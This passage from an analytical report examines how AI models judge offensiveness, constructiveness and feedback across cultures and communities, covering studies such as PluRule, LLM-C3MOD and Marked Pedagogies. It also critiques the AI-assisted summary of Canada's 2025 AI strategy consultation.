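All three prompts beat the ordinary prompt in most cases, and the last two usually worked better than the simple persona. But the simple persona made little difference for Black women and Native American men. It made the predictions worse for Hispanic women, and neither of the other two prompts improved them.

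Atil and colleagues noticed that models called fewer posts offensive when given a persona. This could improve accuracy even if the model learned nothing about the group. Suppose group A calls 40 of 100 posts offensive, and group B calls the same 40 and another 25 offensive. Without a persona, a model flags all 40 of A's posts and 20 of the 25 that only B objects to. It makes 20 mistakes by A's standard and 5 by B's. If any persona makes it drop 10 of those 20 extra flags, it makes 10 mistakes by A's standard and 15 by B's. The model would appear to have become better at judging as A does and worse at judging as B does, although both personas changed its answers in the same way.

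This probably explains part of the result for Hispanic women, who called 65% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group. It can't explain everything, because Native American men called only 41% offensive and the simple persona barely helped for them either. However, they rated just 471 posts, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. Groups also rated different sets of posts, which may account for some of the difference between groups.

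Running all four prompts and combining the answers with a small classifier gave the best results. But the classifier had to learn from posts that members of each group had already labelled, so an operator who can use this method already knows a good deal about what the group thinks. Without such labels, an operator can't tell whether a persona has made the model more accurate or only more lenient.

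### Explaining Korean comments to outsiders

A model may do better when given facts about a culture than when told to imagine belonging to it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM-C3MOD* with Korean comments on news stories and videos. They first asked two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, to judge 16 comments in English translation. The students agreed with Korean raters 56% of the time.

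The two students struggled with some comments because they lacked background knowledge. Neither knew of the Northwest Youth League, so they couldn't judge a comment that compared a government to it. They understood the words of other comments but not the feelings behind them. They marked a call to root out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because it sounded violent, while the Korean raters had found it acceptable. Koreans widely condemn the people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule.

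The researchers then built a system with three steps. First, GPT-4o picks out the parts of a comment that need cultural knowledge, searches the web and writes a neutral explanation that doesn't say whether the comment is offensive. Three copies of GPT-4o then judge the comment using this explanation. If they disagree, three people who don't speak Korean read the comment and the explanation, and vote.

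In a small test of the explanations alone, three non-Koreans and three copies of GPT-4o each judged 12 comments. The explanations raised the people's correct answers from about 8 out of 36 (22%) to 22 (61%), and GPT-4o's from 24 (67%) to 33 (92%). The people judged the same comments twice, so the second look may also have helped them.

The whole system did less well on a larger set of 171 comments. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of about 12 correct decisions. Roughly nine of these came from the 143 comments on which the copies of GPT-4o agreed and no people were involved. People decided the other 28 comments and got 21 right, about two more than GPT-4o alone. The explanations therefore seem to have improved accuracy more than the human votes did, although people saw only the hardest cases.

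The improvement also depended on the type of comment. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% for comments that relied on internet jokes and from 69% to 78% for those that relied on shared feelings. It fell from 78% to 75% for comments that required factual knowledge, perhaps because GPT-4o already knew most of the facts.

This kind of explanation tells an outsider how most Koreans see a subject. It may be less useful when Koreans disagree with each other, because a neutral summary of what "Koreans feel" would leave some of them out.

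### What a forum's rules leave unsaid

Online communities can differ as much as countries, and many write their standards down. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, which are run by volunteer moderators. A mocking remark about someone's looks is welcome on r/RoastMe, where people post photographs of themselves to be insulted, but would break the rules of most other communities.

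In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such rules. They searched old Reddit discussions for comments in which a moderator had told someone which rule they had broken, and found 13,371 violations from 1,989 communities. They paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on. The model was given the community's rules and had to identify which one a comment broke, if any.

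GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, judged 57.7% of the comments correctly. A program that always answered "no rules broken" would have scored 50% without finding a single violation, so comparing the two scores understates GPT-5.2's ability. The model named the right rule for 43% of the violations, while random guessing among the seven or eight rules in a typical community would get about 12%. But GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged 28% of the acceptable comments, which is more than any busy forum could tolerate.

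It did best on rules that most communities share, such as civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%). It did worse than the 50% baseline on rules about relevance (44%) and low-effort comments (43%), where moderators have to know what their community expects.

Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes would have done little harm. In a discussion about a hotel on r/santamonica, someone wrote that another user must work for the hotel's owner, and called the owner "a right wing a-hole". The moderators cited a local rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, which seems just as reasonable. The comment would have been removed under either rule, but its author would have received a different explanation.

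The labels aren't perfect either. Kachwala and colleagues matched moderation decisions made up to 2023 with rules collected in 2025, and some rules may have changed in between. Some comments counted as acceptable may also be ones that moderators missed.

Moderators often apply standards that the written rules don't contain. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that ChatGPT predicted moderators' decisions no better when given a community's full rules than when given only its name. The official text of the more specific rules was often not enough to infer the criteria moderators actually used.

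Past moderation decisions can supply some of what a community's rules omit. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran the PluRule test on Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. They gave Jev the community's rules, either alone or with five earlier decisions about similar comments from the same community.

| Test | What Jev received | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments passed | Overall accuracy |
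|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest communities | Rules | 37.1% | 68.3% | 52.7% |
| Six largest communities | Rules and past decisions | 62.3% | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Full test set | Rules | 35.3% | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| Full test set | Rules and past decisions | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |

The past decisions helped Jev find many more violations without wrongly flagging more comments. One reason for the smaller gain on the full test set is that 1,128 of its communities had only one recorded violation, which was part of the test. Jev therefore had no past decisions to use for about 40% of the test pairs. If accuracy stayed the same for those pairs, it rose by almost nine percentage points for the rest.

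Past decisions don't help every model. Laya, a similar model, became slightly less accurate with them in the six largest communities and improved by only 1.4 points on the full test set. But past decisions can also help outside small communities with unusual customs. They raised Jev's accuracy from 29% to 52% when it had to apply Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, so a large company's written policy evidently leaves a lot out too.

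Another option is to train models on moderators' decisions. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. These models also worked on communities and rules that weren't in the training data. A model can apparently learn something general about how moderators read rules, which should help new forums that have no past decisions to train on.

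A forum's standard also covers what its members like, and toxicity scores are a poor guide to that. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick out the comments with the most votes, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. When a highly rated comment was paired with an ordinary one, choosing the less toxic comment would have identified the highly rated one about 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Models trained on a community's own comments reached 74%, while the best result from prompting a model was 62%. Jokes and early replies also attract votes, so vote counts measure popularity as well as approval.

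According to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026), Reddit already offers moderators an optional tool, Rules Hub, that uses language models to judge whether a comment violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Reddit has tested it in more than 700 communities. Moderators choose whether the tool removes comments or only flags them for review.

Flagging seems the safer choice for now. In the six largest communities of the PluRule test, Jev was at least 80% confident in 45% of its decisions, but one in five of those was wrong. The Rules Hub uses different models and may do better, but its moderators would have to check a sample of its decisions to find out.

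### When the local majority dislikes someone

All these methods try to bring a model closer to local opinion. A serious objection is that local opinion may be hostile to some of the people it affects. If most members of a forum despise a minority, the more closely a model matches their standard, the more abuse of that minority it will classify as ordinary conversation.

A possible example in Lee and colleagues' data is a post from Singapore that called the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Most of the Australian and British raters labelled it as hate, but most of the Singaporean ones did not. The Singaporeans may have understood the context better. But Malays make up only about one in seven Singaporeans, so five raters drawn at random would include no Malays nearly half the time, and a majority of Malays only about 2% of the time. The "Singaporean" label is therefore very unlikely to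 represent the people the post describes.

Davani and colleagues argue that a rater study describes opinions and doesn't determine what a platform should allow. They write that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive doesn't necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group, and that no culture's labels are more correct than another's. This is a sensible warning against misusing the data, but operators still have to apply some standard, and the warning doesn't help them choose one.

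Defenders of local norms can also point out that a single global standard still reflects the views of particular groups. GPT-4's judgments were closest to those of American raters, and Perspective's scores for racist posts were closest to the ratings of people with racist beliefs. Kachwala and colleagues cite research showing that centralised platforms remove more content from marginalised groups because they enforce mainstream norms. Local rules can also protect people a general policy might overlook. The rules of r/santamonica, for instance, specifically forbid hateful speech about homeless people.

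This shows that global standards can harm minorities, but it doesn't show that local standards are safe. A common compromise is to set a minimum that no community may go below. Reddit does this by combining platform-wide rules with each community's own. Communities can then be stricter than the minimum, or more relaxed about anything it doesn't cover. People will still dispute where to set the minimum, for the same reasons, but they will have less to dispute, because a rule against threats or dehumanising language doesn't require everyone to agree about swearing or sarcasm.

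Another proposal is to give more weight to the people a comment targets. Atil and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that members of the targeted group should label it. Malay raters would then have judged the Singaporean post. This works less well when the group is powerful or the comment criticises its beliefs. If only believers judged comments about their religion, people who had left it might be unable to explain why they left. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so someone would have to choose which of them to ask.

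Whether the target has consented separates many of these cases better than where the exchange takes place. People who post their photograph on r/RoastMe have asked for insults, and friends who swear at each other have both accepted it. A minority that a forum mocks in its absence has not agreed to this, however normal the mockery is there. An operator could therefore let a community decide how its members speak to one another, and apply the platform's minimum standards to how they speak about everyone else. This would not resolve the case of members who belong to the mocked group but stay silent because they want to remain in the forum. Their objection would not appear in the written rules or the record of past decisions.

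## What models treat as constructive feedback, and for whom

Besides hiding attacks, an agent can promote the comments it considers best or help people rewrite their own. Both tasks need a standard of constructiveness. A comment or piece of feedback is constructive if, in the view of a given community, it helps a discussion or a person improve.

### Harsh but useful, polite but empty

*Constructive Language in News Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) bases its definition of constructive comments on a survey of internet users, who described them as comments that aim for civil dialogue, stay relevant to the article, address specific points and support them with evidence.

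This description includes civility, but a comment can help a discussion without being civil. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. A reader called Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Hillary Clinton "ethically challenged", then argued that the next female candidate should outshine her male opponent instead of sinking to his level. The comment is harsh, but it makes an argument that others can answer. Another reader wrote, "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!", which is polite but adds nothing to the discussion.

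In the 2017 data, 18% of constructive comments were toxic, compared with 21% of the others. A filter that removed every toxic comment would remove 18% of the constructive ones and keep 79% of the rest. In the 2020 study, raters labeled 12,000 comments, and the correlation between constructiveness and toxicity scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's service, was −0.02. The newspaper had already removed the worst comments, so the link might be stronger on an unmoderated site.

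The raters also marked which characteristics each comment had, and the researchers calculated how strongly each characteristic predicted the overall verdict. Lack of substance counted against a comment three times as heavily as disrespect (−1.17 compared with −0.39). Encouraging dialogue (0.77) and offering a solution (0.74) counted most in a comment's favour.

Raters tended to find comments constructive when they agreed with them (a correlation of 0.56). But when one rater agreed with a comment and another disagreed, they still gave it the same label 81% of the time. Agreement on the labels was high overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71). This may be partly because the researchers recruited only in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and dropped raters who gave too many wrong answers to test questions, which could have excluded people with a different idea of constructiveness.

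Programs that detect constructive comments rely on features of the text. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, list those identified in earlier research: length, named people and places, connectives such as "therefore", reasoning verbs such as "cause", signs of politeness such as thanks, and little hedging. They note that these features come mostly from discussions on Western news sites. Length is an especially strong predictor, so a simple program is easy to fool with padding.

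Some definitions rule out harsh comments. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) uses a classifier that detects specific or well-reasoned points made "without disrespect or provocation". The comment about Trump and Clinton would fail this standard however good its argument was.

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) uses a different definition, counting a comment as constructive if it shows a prosocial attitude, for instance by objecting to hostility, comforting its target or giving reasoned criticism. "Ignore him, you did nothing wrong" would count, although Kolhatkar and Thain's raters would probably have found it insubstantial. In this scheme, a comment can be both hateful and constructive.

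Agreement on constructiveness was only 0.45 for the English tweets, most of which were about American politics. The raters were all Danish students, so American raters might have labeled the tweets differently. Small models trained on the English and Danish labels clearly outperformed Jev, the ready-made classifier that had performed poorly on Reddit's rules, especially in Danish.

### What GPT-4 rewarded and what people rewarded

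Shahid and colleagues tested whether people and a model agree about what is constructive. They had GPT-4 write replies in two styles to Reddit threads containing hostility towards gay people or Muslims, taken from American forums and an Indian one. A "logical" reply took a clear position and supported it, while a "dialectical" reply weighed both sides and looked for a middle way. Psychologists have found that people in individualistic cultures such as the United States tend to prefer the logical style, and people in collectivist cultures such as India tend to prefer the dialectical style.

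In the first experiment, 99 people from the two countries compared pairs of replies that took the same side in different styles. They called the dialectical reply more constructive 68% of the time, and GPT-4, which also judged such pairs, did so 84% of the time. Americans chose it slightly more often than Indians (73% compared with 65%), contrary to what one would expect from the psychological research.

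The judges also picked reasons for their choices from a list. The table shows the share of all the reasons given.

| Reason | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Balances different viewpoints | 18% | 25% |
| Polite and respectful | 18% | 24% |

People most often chose the presence of solutions (23%) and the use of logic and facts (21%), and they emphasised logic and facts more than GPT-4 did. The differences are small, and some of them follow from which replies each judge picked. Dialectical replies are balanced by definition, so a judge who picks more of them will mention balance more often. GPT-4 seems to exaggerate a preference that people share.

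In the second experiment, another 103 people wrote replies, either alone or with GPT-4's help. Those with help wrote a draft, chose instructions such as "Use polite and respectful tone", and could then accept, edit, reject or regenerate the result. A separate group of 157 people judged GPT-4's own replies more constructive than replies people wrote alone in 74% of pairs, and jointly written replies more constructive than those written alone in 64%. The study reports that people were 8.51 times more likely to choose GPT-4's reply than the human one, but that figure is an odds ratio, and they chose GPT-4's reply just under three times as often.

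The comparison also favoured GPT-4 because the researchers used only those of its replies whose style human annotators had recognised, but applied no such check to the human replies. They measured how constructive a reply seemed, but did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind or improved the thread.

GPT-4's rewriting made drafts longer, more positive and less toxic, and may also have made them harder to read. Their score on the SMOG index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, rose from 5.9 to 14.8. The study mistakenly describes this rise as better readability. SMOG is unreliable for such short comments, but if the change is real, GPT-4 turned text that a twelve-year-old could read into text for university students.

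### When a model steps into a dispute

An agent can also intervene between two people who are arguing. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,661 English-language conversations that GPT-4o mini wrote for fictional speakers from different countries. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour, and a mediator points out that both want a pleasant place to live.

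The test relies on Milton Bennett's theory of six stages of sensitivity to other cultures. In the first three, a person doesn't notice a cultural difference (denial), sees it as a threat (defence) or assumes that everyone is the same (minimisation). The later stages are acceptance, adaptation and integration. People in each of the first three stages need a different response. Emphasising shared concerns can calm someone in the defence stage, but would encourage someone in the minimisation stage to keep ignoring the difference.

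Six models first had to say at which of six turns a mediator should step in. They were right between 11% and 36% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Five of them intervened too early in 64% to 84% of conversations, usually choosing one of the first few turns regardless of what the speakers had said. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made five of the six less accurate.

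Exact timing is a strict test, because a good human mediator might step in one turn earlier or later. But the average error was more than one turn for every model, and about two and a half turns for the worst.

The researchers then gave the models the right moment and measured what their intervention achieved. Another model continued the conversation, and a model judged the speaker's stage at each turn. With the stages numbered from 0 to 5, the score is

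score = ∫₀¹ (s(τ) − s₀) dτ

where s₀ is the stage before the intervention and s(τ) the stage at time τ (tau), which runs from 0 to 1 over the rest of the conversation. A speaker who moves from defence (1) to acceptance (3) halfway through and stays there scores about 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Without guidance, the models scored between 0.68 and 1.44. With a description of the right strategy for the speaker's stage, they scored between 0.74 and 1.54. The reference interventions, written with that guidance when the researchers built the test, averaged 1.64. The three strongest models were rated separately on how faithfully they followed the strategy. Guidance raised those ratings from between 3.3 and 3.8 to almost 5 out of 5, but improved the conversations by only 0.1 to 0.2 of a stage. Following the prescribed strategy therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least with simulated speakers.

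Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the smaller models. Before the models began to write, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's stage from this activity about 95% of the time, even without guidance. By the end of the reply, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 83%. The researchers conclude that the models contain the relevant information but fail to use it. Further training on such conversations raised the three models' timing accuracy to between 92% and 98%, though they may partly have learned where GPT-4o mini tends to put a conflict.

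The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Defining success is a harder problem. The researchers acknowledge that someone who says "I see your point" may only be avoiding an argument. The scale also gives a higher rank to accepting another culture's view as equally valid than to defending one's own. That suits a quarrel between neighbours better than a dispute about whether daughters should go to school. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theory to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric.

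### Different feedback on the same essay

A model may change its feedback on someone's work according to who it thinks the person is. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. They then repeated the request with one sentence added about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." The essays stayed the same, so only that sentence and the models' random variation could change the feedback.

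The table lists some of the words that became more or less common. The comparison is with White students for race, male students for gender, and no description for the other two.

| Student described as | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, vocabulary, tense | evidence, argument, counterargument |
| Having a learning disability | great, easier, shorter | reasoning, specific, analysis |
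| Black | great, powerful, experience | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic | English, family, cultural | evidence, claim, argument |
| Asian | respect, culture, academic | evidence, directly, unclear |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | specific, data, claim |

Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students, and those with learning disabilities, received more praise and less criticism. Researchers have found a similar pattern in teachers, who sometimes avoid criticising minority students for fear of seeming racist. Students who aren't told that a claim lacks evidence may not know to fix it.

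The 20 words most typical of feedback for English learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the feedback when the prompt said the student was an English learner. The equivalent words for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. These increases are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the words for being more common in the same feedback. Word counts also don't measure how much worse any one student's feedback was, or whether students learned less.

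Some of the changes are defensible. The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and a teacher might well give a language learner more help with verb tenses. But this help replaced comments on the argument, which language learners need as much as anyone. The extra English corrections for students described only as Hispanic are much harder to defend, because their essays contained exactly the same mistakes as those attributed to White students.

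Many teachers might leave a student's name on an essay, though few would state the student's race in a prompt. Tan and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they used names associated with a race or gender instead of a description.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, studied how a writer's gender affects the feedback six models give. In one test, they described the writer as either John from a boys' school or Emily from a girls' school. This measurably changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models.

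In another test, the researchers said nothing about the author and swapped gendered words inside the essay, changing "he" to "she" or the reverse. All six models' feedback shifted when female words replaced male ones, but no model's feedback shifted reliably when male words replaced female ones. The two directions used different sets of 300 essays, so the essays themselves may explain the difference.

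The two studies have conflicting results on how gender affects directness. Du and colleagues found more controlling language, such as "you must", with female cues and more open suggestions, such as "you could explore", with male ones. Tan and colleagues found that "consider" and "may" were more common in feedback to girls. Gender evidently affects the feedback of some models, but the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the prompt.

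### The university on a paper

The rating a model gives a scientific paper can depend on the author's university. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, changing the author's university but not the paper. Ratings were equal in most comparisons, but when they differed, all nine models favoured highly ranked universities more often than lower-ranked ones. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the highly ranked university higher in 25% of comparisons and the version from the lower-ranked one higher in 7%.

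Whole-number ratings can hide a preference. For example, a model might give a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 under one university's name, and 70% and 30% under another's. It would report a 6 both times, although its expected ratings would be 6.4 and 6.3. Ministral 8B's expected ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 69% of comparisons for accepted papers, while its reported ratings did so in only 4%. The 69% counts even tiny differences, so it shows how consistent the preference is but not how large.

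In one reported comparison, the model QwQ-32B would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers when they carried a highly ranked university's name and 7.9% when they carried a lower-ranked one's. One review said that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", while another called its authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign".

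The experiment can't fully separate a university's rank from its country, because the researchers matched the authors' names to the country of each university. Some models favoured men and others favoured women. Models also gave higher ratings to professors than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 leading publications than to those with none.

Models may also assume a track record for an author when the prompt doesn't include one. *Prestige over merit* (2025), another audit of AI peer review, examined model-generated publication records, in which men's papers averaged 10.2 citations in their first year and women's averaged 8.8.

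A reviewer has the whole paper, unlike an agent that sees only a short excerpt of a news story, so knowing the author's university adds little. A journal can remove the university's name before a model reads the paper. Hiding the author's identity is harder with school essays, because a student's own experiences often reveal who wrote them.

### What a polite rewrite loses

*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) includes a blunt comment from a programmer reviewing a colleague's code: "I tried patching this in locally and it doesn't compile." The reviewer meant that the program would no longer build after they added the change to their own copy.

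Suppose the reviewer continues, "You obviously never ran it. Don't merge this until it builds." A model asked for a more respectful version might write, "Thank you for your work on this! It may be worth double-checking that everything builds smoothly before we move forward."

| Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "You obviously never ran it" | "Thank you for your work on this!" | Thanks replace an accusation |
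| "I tried patching this in locally" | Left out | The evidence disappears |
| "it doesn't compile" | "It may be worth double-checking" | A fact becomes a possibility |
| "Don't merge this until it builds" | "before we move forward" | A condition becomes a suggestion |

Dropping the accusation is an improvement, especially as the reviewer can't know whether it is true. The other changes make the comment less useful. A colleague used to indirect English might understand that the code is broken, but someone from a more direct culture could take the advice as optional and merge the code. "I tried patching this in locally and it doesn't compile. Please fix that before you merge it" would be just as civil and keep all the important information.

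Shahid and colleagues found similar losses in real use. GPT-4 changed the writer's stated opinion in 12 of its rewrites (12.7% by their count), mostly when that opinion lay between the two extremes. One Indian participant supported protecting gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4's rewrite supported same-sex marriage. Another participant had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". The participant rejected the new phrase, which turns a criticism into something close to a compliment, though many readers would prefer it.

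### One style for everyone

Critics worry that such tools will push everyone towards the same mild, balanced style. Shahid and colleagues warn that people may adjust their opinions to fit what a model treats as constructive. One Muslim participant accepted a "neutral" rewrite of a reply to an anti-Muslim thread, suspecting that their views were "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". Some participants complained that GPT-4's versions were too moderate or sounded like a human resources department. The researchers also cite critics who argue that these tools favour highly educated people, who already write in the expected style.

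In the experiment, replies written with GPT-4 were no more alike in wording or meaning than those people wrote alone, and their vocabulary was more varied. But these measures compare words and topics, so they could miss a shared tone, and GPT-4's versions were consistently more polite and positive than the drafts. Participants also had to write a draft first, which probably protected their own ideas. Shahid and colleagues cite research in which models that suggested text as people typed made their writing more alike and moved Indian writers towards Western styles.

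Defenders reply that people ask for this help. Participants accepted 62% of GPT-4's suggestions, and one American was glad to have help removing "my own potential bias". Indian participants were more satisfied with their final replies than Americans were, perhaps because more of them were writing in a second language. People who would otherwise stay silent may be better off writing in a standard style.

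The experiment gives only limited support to this reply. Participants were asked to be constructive and had to use GPT-4 at least once. The request for a polite tone made up 23% of the instructions they chose, but random choice among the five ready-made instructions would have given it about 20%. None of the five was for keeping a reply blunt. Only three people wrote their own instructions, which included "Be passive aggressive" as well as "Make the comment kind". A better test would add a blunt option and measure how many people chose it.

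Even if most people want polite rewrites, this only justifies offering them. A website that ranks comments by constructiveness applies the same preference to people who never asked for a rewrite. If its classifier ranks disrespectful comments lower, people who choose to stay blunt will have fewer readers, however good their arguments are.

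## Hidden standards, accusations of bias and loss of trust

People whose blunt comments drop down a page usually see only that few readers reply. The website may be following a rule about politeness, but it rarely shows it to them. This is opacity, which means that people affected by a judgement can't see the standard applied or what was left out. Opacity can make an ordinary disagreement about standards look like bad faith.

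### How a missing rule creates suspicion

In the earlier example of a plan to close a high street to cars, eight of 100 commenters asked how disabled residents would reach the pharmacy. If the council publishes an AI summary that doesn't mention the pharmacy, one of the eight might notice because she knows what she wrote, but other readers can't, since the summary doesn't list what it leaves out.

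She then has to guess the reason. The agent may have divided the space by numbers or filed her question under "supports the plan", or someone at the council may have told it to avoid awkward questions. All three would produce the same page, so her guess depends on what she already thinks of the council.

Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that the council hides awkward questions. If it does, the pharmacy is certain to be missing from the summary. If it doesn't, the agent still has a 30% chance of leaving it out. After reading the summary, her suspicion should rise to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. A neighbour who started at 50% should now be at 77%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same summary, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points.

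Suppose the council had announced that the summary would include only points made by at least 10% of commenters. Both would expect the omission whether or not the council was hiding anything, so their suspicions would stay at 10% and 50%. A published rule can stop an omission from adding to people's distrust, but it doesn't remove their existing distrust. The neighbour may also suspect that the council chose 10% to keep the pharmacy out.

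### Canada's 64,600 responses

In October 2025 Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports. The ministry published its summary of the answers and reports on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a survey program analysed keywords, topics and sentiment. Four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) then processed the submissions and helped sort them into themes. People reviewed the results at several stages. The final report used the models' output, some of it paraphrased and some word for word. The ministry called this "thorough, unbiased reporting in record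 time".

| What the ministry disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|
| The names of the four models | The prompts, and why it needed four models |
| That people reviewed the output | How they checked it, and how much of it |
| A success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers | How it defined success |
| That some of the text came from models | Which passages |
| The themes that people raised | How many people raised each one |

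The 90% figure allows for up to 6,460 wrongly sorted answers and doesn't show which ones. If 600 answers raised an unusual concern and the models misfiled every one of them, the success rate could still be 99%. This is a realistic worry because models tend to represent minority views less well in summaries. The ministry consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to improve the search for "meaningful minority opinions", but the ministry didn't explain how rare a view could be and still count.

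A correct percentage can mislead when the total behind it is missing. The ministry's web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, lists the sectors the ministry heard from, starting with technology at 35%. The full report shows that only 1,860 participants named a sector, so the 35% is 645 people, under 6% of everyone who took part.

Some critics' views were missing from the submissions, so no model could have found them there. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter objecting to the one-month deadline and the make-up of the task force. Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, reports that this group boycotted the consultation and set up its own, and that the ministry's summary doesn't mention the controversy.

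In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost called the consultation a "mystery box". Respondents couldn't opt out of having models process their answers, and the ministry didn't say whether personal data had left the country, although three of the four models came from American companies. Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a role in consultations of this size, but wants a method that outsiders can verify.

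Scassa, a legal scholar, is more positive about the ministry's openness. The ministry published the public's answers and the experts' reports along with the summary, so critics could start checking at once without filing access-to-information requests. She suspects that governments have already used AI on other consultations without disclosing it. But she warns that a technical account of a method can make it seem more rigorous than it is.

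*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in another Canadian disclosure, the federal government's public register of 409 AI systems. The register describes what the systems do but contains little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability". In the consultation, too, the models' names are public but not the human decisions about what to ask them and what to keep.

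### Was the consensus an illusion?

The law professor Michael Geist made the best-known criticism in *An Illusion of Consensus*. He asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the main themes and disagreements in the 32 expert reports. By his account, the experts warned that Canada does excellent research but fails to turn it into products and companies, and some blamed slow government. They also disagreed about how soon to regulate. He argues that the ministry's summary turned these warnings and disputes into a list of balanced priorities.

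His evidence has an obvious weakness, because he checked one set of AI summaries against another. He also asked for disagreements, while the ministry says it used its models to "identify common themes". A model asked for common themes will report more agreement, so the different requests could explain much of what he found, even if no one softened anything on purpose.

Michael Geist's own summary also smoothed over some disagreement. *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote, opens by describing a "striking level of consensus on diagnosis". It treats the dispute over regulation as one about sequencing, not about whether to regulate. But it gives the disagreements their own section.

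Better evidence comes from the technology news site BetaKit, where a reporter read all 348 pages. *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* found that the experts agreed closely on the problems but differed widely on what to do about them. Daniel Debow of the group Build Canada wanted light rules and opposed reviving the country's failed AI bill. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted red lines for the riskiest uses and an independent regulator. The ministry's summary of the expert reports mentions "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation, but not this dispute.

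Geist is right about regulation, but some of his other complaints go too far. He writes that the summary doesn't acknowledge that Canada's slowness may be hurting the country. The summary is never that blunt, but it lists outdated computer systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" among the barriers to adopting AI.

His comparison also leaves out the 64,600 public answers, which the ministry summarised separately. That part of the report openly describes people as divided between optimism and scepticism. In the body of the report, many respondents demand strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties for companies that don't comply, but the conclusion softens this to a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy.

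Scassa considers this a convenient consensus, close to what the government already had in mind. She slightly overstates the change, since the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, under security. But anyone can compare the two passages without using a model, so her evidence is stronger than Geist's comparison.

None of this shows who softened the conclusion. A model may have written the milder version, or an official may have edited the text. The human reviewers may have missed the difference or preferred the milder version. The ministry's assurance that people checked the output doesn't rule out a human source, because people can introduce a slant as well as remove one. Publishing the models' drafts alongside the final text would have shown who made the change.

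### What a keyword count can show

BetaKit also tried to supply the missing numbers. For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, its staff listed words for four themes and had a program count how often those words appeared in the public's answers.

| Theme | Share of entries that mention it |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

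Elsewhere the article gives 35.6% for economic benefits and 34.6% for AI harms, without explaining how these figures relate to the others. The count can't show that the public is divided, as BetaKit concludes, because the 35% who mentioned growth and the 32% who mentioned ethical harms could be different people or almost all the same ones. The program also counted words rather than opinions, so "privacy rules are strangling start-ups" would probably count as concern about harm.

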